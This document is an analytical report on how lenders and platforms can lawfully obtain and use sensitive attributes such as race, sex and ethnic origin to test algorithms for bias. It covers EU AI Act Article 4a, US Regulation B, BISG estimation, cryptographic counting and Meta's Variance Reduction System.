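EDRi and its partners opposed the whole Omnibus. They object that Article 4a lets many more organisations process sensitive data when developing and using AI, and may make such processing normal instead of exceptional. They also distrust pseudonymisation, because someone who knows enough about a person can often find them in a detailed file even without their name, and advanced AI tools make this easier. This objection is strong for credit files that are too detailed to anonymise, which are also the files for which a lender most needs Article 4a. Pseudonymisation is only one of the safeguards, but the others depend on the lender's staff following the rules.

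The European Disability Forum represents people whose health data Article 4a covers. In *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal*, it agrees that organisations must find and correct bias, but objects that they may now use data about people's disabilities without their consent and will often decide for themselves whether they need the data. It says that industry pushed for the change, and that equality bodies and human rights institutions warned against normalising large-scale collection. More than 80 children's rights organisations and other groups had asked legislators to exclude children's data, but the final text does not exclude it.

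Replacing the permission with consent would bring back the problem of people who decline to answer. But the Forum is right that nobody has to approve the processing in advance. The lender writes its own explanation of why it needed the data, and a regulator may never read it. The Forum also worries that developers of speech recognition could use recordings of disabled people with unusual speech patterns to improve a product and call it bias correction. Article 4a gives the speakers no payment or share of control in return, although the strict necessity requirement should at least exclude recordings that only make the product more attractive to buyers.

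Both organisations point out that the permission covers more systems than the duty. EDRi sees an oversight gap, since systems outside the high-risk category escape most of the AI Act's requirements. The gap is smaller than it appears, because the GDPR still applies to those systems in full and the EDPB and EDPS consider data-protection authorities primarily responsible for supervising Article 4a. However, those authorities specialise in privacy and may be less able to judge the quality of a bias test. Equality bodies have that expertise, but the Omnibus makes them request documents about high-risk systems through a market surveillance authority. The original Act let them ask companies directly. Equality bodies keep any powers they have under other laws.

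A second Commission proposal would change the GDPR itself and could loosen the ban further. The National Bar Council of Attorneys-at-Law's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) identifies it as COM(2025) 837. According to EDRi, the proposal would create further exceptions for sensitive data in AI development, including where developers find it impossible or disproportionately difficult to remove such data. This would matter for language models, whose training text is full of remarks about people's health, religion and politics. The proposal was still pending in June 2026, and the Omnibus adopted in July left the text of Article 9 unchanged.

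### Permission to process is not permission to discriminate

Article 4a lifts only the ban on processing. It does not amend the equality directives or add an exception to the rule against direct discrimination. If the lender collected ethnic data in compliance with Article 4a and then lowered the threshold for minority applicants only, it would still need a basis in the rules on positive action, because holding the data lawfully is not a defence to direct discrimination.

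A lender that does not test its model also faces legal risk. The final sentence of Article 4a's second paragraph means only that this paragraph creates no duty to test. If a rejected applicant presents facts that suggest indirect discrimination, the lender must still justify its model, and since July 2026 it can no longer easily reply that the GDPR prevented it from checking. A lender that tested, found a gap and left the model unchanged is in a worse position, because its own records would help the applicant prove the case.

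| Use | By sex | By ethnic origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collecting or inferring | Ordinary GDPR rules | Barred without an exception, such as valid consent or Article 4a |
| 2. Measuring outcomes | Ordinary GDPR rules | Article 4a permits it if strictly necessary |
| 3. Training | Ordinary GDPR rules | Article 4a permits it if strictly necessary to correct a bias |
| 4. Choosing between finished models | Ordinary GDPR rules | Article 4a permits it if strictly necessary |
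| 5. Deciding on a person | Article 9 does not apply, but equality law generally forbids it | Article 4a does not fit, and equality law generally forbids it |
| 6. Representing inside the model | Ordinary GDPR rules | Unsettled |

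## How to obtain the attribute when collecting it is restricted

Data protection law restricts when European lenders can collect data on applicants' ethnic origin. In the US, the restriction comes from credit discrimination law itself, because Regulation B forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The lender in the example therefore can't just add a question about sex to its personal loan application form.

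### When a US lender may ask

The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* contains the ban and its exceptions. The largest exception covers home loans, for which most lenders must ask about race, ethnicity and sex and report the answers. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) notes that this year's amendments left the mortgage reporting law unchanged. A bank may therefore have to ask a customer's sex on a mortgage application, though it is not allowed to ask on a car loan application.

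A similar duty for small-business loans will begin on 1 January 2028, but the CFPB narrowed it in 2026. The agency raised the minimum for lenders from 100 such loans a year to 1,000 and lowered the maximum annual revenue for borrowers from $5 million to $1 million. The records will show how often lenders refused businesses owned by women, but the agency dropped prices and reasons for refusal from the required data.

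In 2003, the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote Regulation B at the time, created the exception that could help the lender in the example. The Board kept the ban for other loans but let lenders ask for a "self-test" of their compliance. The lender must tell applicants why it is asking, that they need not answer, and that it may not discriminate because of their answer or their silence. The lender can withhold the results from regulators and opposing lawyers, but if the results show a likely violation, the CFPB requires it to take corrective action first.

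The 2026 amendments kept the self-test exception, but it may now cover less. A self-test checks compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the CFPB now says the Act does not cover unintended unequal effects. An opponent could argue that asking about sex only to measure such effects is not a self-test. A lender could answer that a large gap in outcomes may also indicate intentional discrimination.

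Regulation B also lets any lender ask for a title, such as Ms or Mr, if the form says that giving one is optional. A title would reveal the sex of most applicants who give one. But voluntary answers are misleading when the people who decline differ from those who respond, as in the earlier calculation, where a 40-point gap appeared to be 13 points.

### What large employers must report

Under employment law, by contrast, the EEOC has since 1966 required companies with at least 100 employees to report each year how many workers of each sex, race and ethnicity they have in ten broad job categories. Greene (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the agency voted two to one in July to propose ending the requirement. The agency argues that the data are unnecessary for enforcing the law and may promote discrimination.

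Proskauer's *EEOC Moves to End Demographic Reporting* stresses that the proposal does not change employers' duties until the EEOC adopts a final rule. Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* reports that Colorado will require the same data from July 2027 even if the federal duty ends.

These reports count workers, so they are of little use for evaluating a hiring model. In the hiring version of the example, the employer would report the 80 men and 40 women it hired but not the 20 men and 60 women it rejected, so nobody could calculate selection rates from the report.

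### Estimating race from a surname and an address

A lender that may not ask about race can estimate it. The standard US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the area where the person lives:

P(race | surname, area) = P(surname | race) · P(race | area) / total,

where the total adds up the same product for every race.

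Suppose that 6 in 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in 10,000 white Americans have a certain surname, and that an applicant with that surname lives in an area that is 20% Black and 80% white. The two products are 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is

1.2 / (1.2 + 0.8) = 60%.

If the same person moved to an area that was only 5% Black, the estimate would drop to 24%.

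The formula assumes that a surname is equally common among a group's members wherever they live. But if most Black residents of the first area had recently arrived from Nigeria, perhaps only 2 in 10,000 of them would have the surname, and the correct probability would be 33%. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) shows that the assumption is often false, which makes the estimates systematically inaccurate. It improves them by using voter files that record which surnames occur where.

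The census data behind the estimates also have gaps. The surname list covers only names that occur at least 100 times, according to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019). *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) adds that the census often undercounts minorities and the list omits many of their surnames, so the errors fall unevenly across racial groups.

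US lenders generally treat estimating race for a bias check as lawful, and the CFPB published a version of BISG in 2014. A European lender would need an exception to Article 9 even for estimates, and would often lack the tables BISG needs. *ℓBISG* (2026) points out that few places have statistics on surnames by race, and proposes using lists of names associated with particular groups.

### How wrong estimates distort a gap

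In the version of the lending example with 100 white and 100 Black applicants, the blind model approves 80 white applicants and 40 Black applicants. The table shows what the lender would measure with different errors in its estimates of race.

| Errors in the estimates | Approved among those labelled white | Approved among those labelled Black | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 40 points |
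| One person in five mislabelled at random | 72 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 24 points |
| 50 Black applicants labelled white, 30 of them approved | 110 of 150 | 10 of 50 | 53 points |

Random errors shrink the gap because they mix the groups. The last row could arise if BISG identified only the Black applicants who lived in mostly Black areas, and those applicants were refused more often than other Black applicants. Such errors exaggerate the gap, so a lender can't correct its figure without knowing who is mislabelled.

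An analyst can avoid labels by using the probabilities as weights, so that someone with a 60% estimate counts as 0.6 of a Black applicant and 0.4 of a white one. But *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that this is also biased unless race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same surname, address and other recorded characteristics. For example, suppose 100 applicants share the surname and area from the calculation above. Sixty are Black, of whom 24 are approved, and 40 are white, of whom 32 are approved. Everyone has the same weights, so the method gives both groups an approval rate of 56%, when the actual rates are 40% for Black applicants and 80% for white applicants.

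The paper's remedy is to compare people with different surnames in the same area. Suppose a second surname there is estimated to be 20% Black, and 72% of the people with it are approved, compared with 56% for the first surname, which is estimated to be 60% Black. Moving from 20% to 60% Black lowers approvals by 16 points, which implies a difference of 16 / 0.4 = 40 points between Black and white applicants. In a test on party registration among North Carolina voters, a method built on this idea reduced the error by up to 84%. It works only if the surname itself doesn't affect the decision, which a lender can't assume if its language model reads applicants' names.

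### Leaving the data with a third party

A model can also be checked without giving the lender the attribute. *Fairer Machine Learning in the Real World* (Veale and Binns, 2017) proposes that a trusted third party collect it. The lender would send the third party its decisions and get back approval rates by group. The third party could also help train a fairer model without revealing anyone's race to the lender. Applicants might answer more honestly if the lender never saw their answers, but the third party would hold sensitive data that hackers would want, and somebody would have to pay for the service.

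In the EU, a lender that collected applicants' ethnic origin under Article 4a of the AI Act could not pass the data to an independent body, because no other party may receive them.

It might instead hire the third party as a contractor that acts only on its instructions. The GDPR's definition of "third party" excludes such contractors, which supports reading "other parties" in Article 4a the same way. But the AI Act uses different words, and a regulator could read them strictly because the aim is to stop sensitive data from spreading.

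The safest arrangement is for an independent body to collect ethnic origin directly from applicants with their explicit consent. It would then rely on the GDPR's consent exception and wouldn't need Article 4a. The lender would send the body loan decisions, which do not reveal ethnic origin, and receive only totals. Applicants could refuse more freely if the lender never learned who had answered, though refusals could still distort the totals.

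### Counting without seeing the answers

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust one custodian. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón et al., 2018) proposes splitting each person's attribute between the firm and a regulator so that neither can read it alone.

In a simple version, the application codes women as 1 and men as 0. A woman's browser splits her 1 into two numbers, say 637 for the lender and 364 for the regulator. Together they make 1,001, and dropping the thousands leaves 1. Each number alone is random, so it doesn't reveal her sex. To count the women among the 120 approved applicants, the lender and the regulator each add up their own numbers for those applicants, then combine only the two sums. The last three digits of the total are 040, so 40 of the approved applicants are women.

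Kilbertus and colleagues extend the principle to training a model under a fairness constraint (use 3) and to verifying that a decision came from the model the regulator checked. The method fails if the lender and the regulator secretly pool their numbers, and it can't detect false answers from applicants. Repeated counts can also leak information. If the parties counted the women among all 120 approved applicants and then among 119 of them, the difference would reveal the sex of the person left out.

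*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes a related system at LinkedIn that combines BISG, a small survey of members, and encrypted computation between two parties.

This approach fits Article 4a better than ordinary custody because no other party sees anyone's ethnic origin. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for a recipient who can't realistically identify anyone. Under that ruling, a regulator holding random numbers has a good argument that they are not personal data in its hands, but the Court has not considered split data or Article 4a.

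### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are computer-generated records designed to resemble real ones. Article 4a requires a provider to consider them before it uses real sensitive data. They let developers test software safely, but they can't reveal a pattern that was missing from the generator's training data. Suppose a generator were trained on how employment records differ by sex and, separately, on how they predict repayment overall. It would give women with short employment records a 75% chance of repaying, when the true figure is 80%, and so hide the blind model's mistake. The generator needs real data on sex, employment record and repayment together to produce the true figure, so somebody must still collect them.

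### Meta's Variance Reduction System

The largest public test of using inferred race to correct an algorithm involved housing adverts. In June 2022 the US government accused Meta of using algorithms that relied partly on protected characteristics to choose which Facebook users saw these adverts. Meta settled the case, paid the maximum penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

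Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. For each advert, Meta compares two audiences. One is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has recently seen any advert on Meta, weighted by how many they saw. The other is the people who have actually been shown this advert. The gap between them is

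variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|,

added up over the groups. If men and women are each half of the eligible audience but men receive 40% of the showings, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race with BISG, assigning people to a group if its probability is at least 50%.

To change who sees the advert, Meta adjusts its bid in the automatic auction that decides which advert each user gets. An advert's value in the auction is

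bid × chance that the user responds + quality score.

Suppose the bid is 10, the chance is 2% and the quality score is 0.1. The value is 0.3, which loses to a rival worth 0.35. Multiplying the bid by 1.5 raises the value to 0.4, and the advert wins.

The component that raises or lowers bids receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of variance, but no race or sex label. It can shift who sees an ad towards Black users only by picking up patterns in that summary that go with race. Similarly, the image networks that Lohaus and colleagues studied inferred sex to equalise results. The settlement did not resolve whether a company could lawfully use such a system without a settlement.

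Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted, checked the results every four months. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024 and reports that Meta met every target. The figures are for adverts with more than 1,000 showings.

| Adverts with variance of at most | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, by sex | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 5%, by sex | 84.5% | 89.0% |
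| 10%, by estimated race | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5%, by estimated race | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse recalculated these percentages from totals that Meta supplied, so it could check Meta's arithmetic but not whether Meta had estimated users' race correctly. Without data on individuals, it built a synthetic data set to study the system's settings. In that data set, the results changed with the probability threshold for assigning a race with BISG. Guidehouse accepted Meta's 50% threshold as standard practice.

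Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running 36 pairs of identical adverts, one with the system and one without. In all 18 pairs that tested race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But on average, the adverts run with the system reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per person reached. In four of six tests with a hair-product advert, both groups saw the advert less. The settlement did not rule out levelling down, where equality comes from giving one group less without giving the other more.

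Meta also voluntarily applied the system to job and credit adverts, where it worked less well. Black users made up about 43–44% of the hair-product advert's audience when the researchers labelled it as housing, 55–60% when they labelled it as employment or credit, and 60–65% without the system.

The targets counted showings rather than people, so an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. They also gave every advert equal weight. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings, so Meta could have met a target of 81% while ignoring the adverts users saw most. There is no evidence that it did. Imana and colleagues found that splitting an advert's budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at lower cost.

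The Justice Department said in 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Its case page lists five compliance reports, the last from late 2024. If oversight ended on schedule, Meta can now decide whether to keep the system, though the Fair Housing Act still applies to its housing adverts.

### Objections from the people classified

People reasonably fear that data collected to protect them will be used for something else. The Dutch tax authority kept records of childcare benefit applicants' dual nationality that it should have deleted, and used applicants' nationality in a model that selected claims for closer checks. The country's data protection authority fined it €2.75 million in 2021. Third-party custody and encryption reduce this risk, but BISG doesn't, because anyone with a list of names and addresses can run it without permission.

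Meta added random noise to its counts to prevent anyone from working out an individual user's estimated race. Imana and colleagues object that this makes the system harder to audit, because Meta could blame the noise for any discrepancy. They also doubt that the noise protects users much, since an outsider who knows someone's surname and postcode can make the same estimate.

Estimates also label people in ways they wouldn't choose. A Chinese American woman who takes the surname Smith when she marries becomes more likely to be classified as white. She may never learn of the label, and to correct it she would have to disclose her race, which the estimate was meant to replace. Researchers have also criticised the six categories that BISG normally uses as too few to show the disadvantages of distinct groups. For example, US census statistics have long counted people of Middle Eastern origin as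 white, so a lender that uses those statistics can't measure how it treats Arab Americans.

Small groups can disappear from the results. If a group makes up 1% of an area, BISG gives one of its members a probability above 50% of belonging to it only if their surname is more than 99 times as common in the group as among everyone else. Meta counts everyone who is not white, Black or Hispanic as "other" and leaves out areas with too few residents for BISG to work well. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) adds that the system ignores disability, national origin and combinations such as race and sex together, so an advert could pass the separate tests for race and sex while rarely reaching Black women.

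Asking people directly solves the labelling problem but not the problem of numbers. With 10 Native American applicants, 100 white ones and an overall approval rate of 60%, the margin of error for the gap is about

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/10 + 1/100)) ≈ 32 points.

A lender with few Native American applicants could refuse them far more often than white applicants and still be unable to tell whether the difference was due to chance. Pooling several years of applications would give a clearer answer, but the lender would have to keep the sensitive data for longer.
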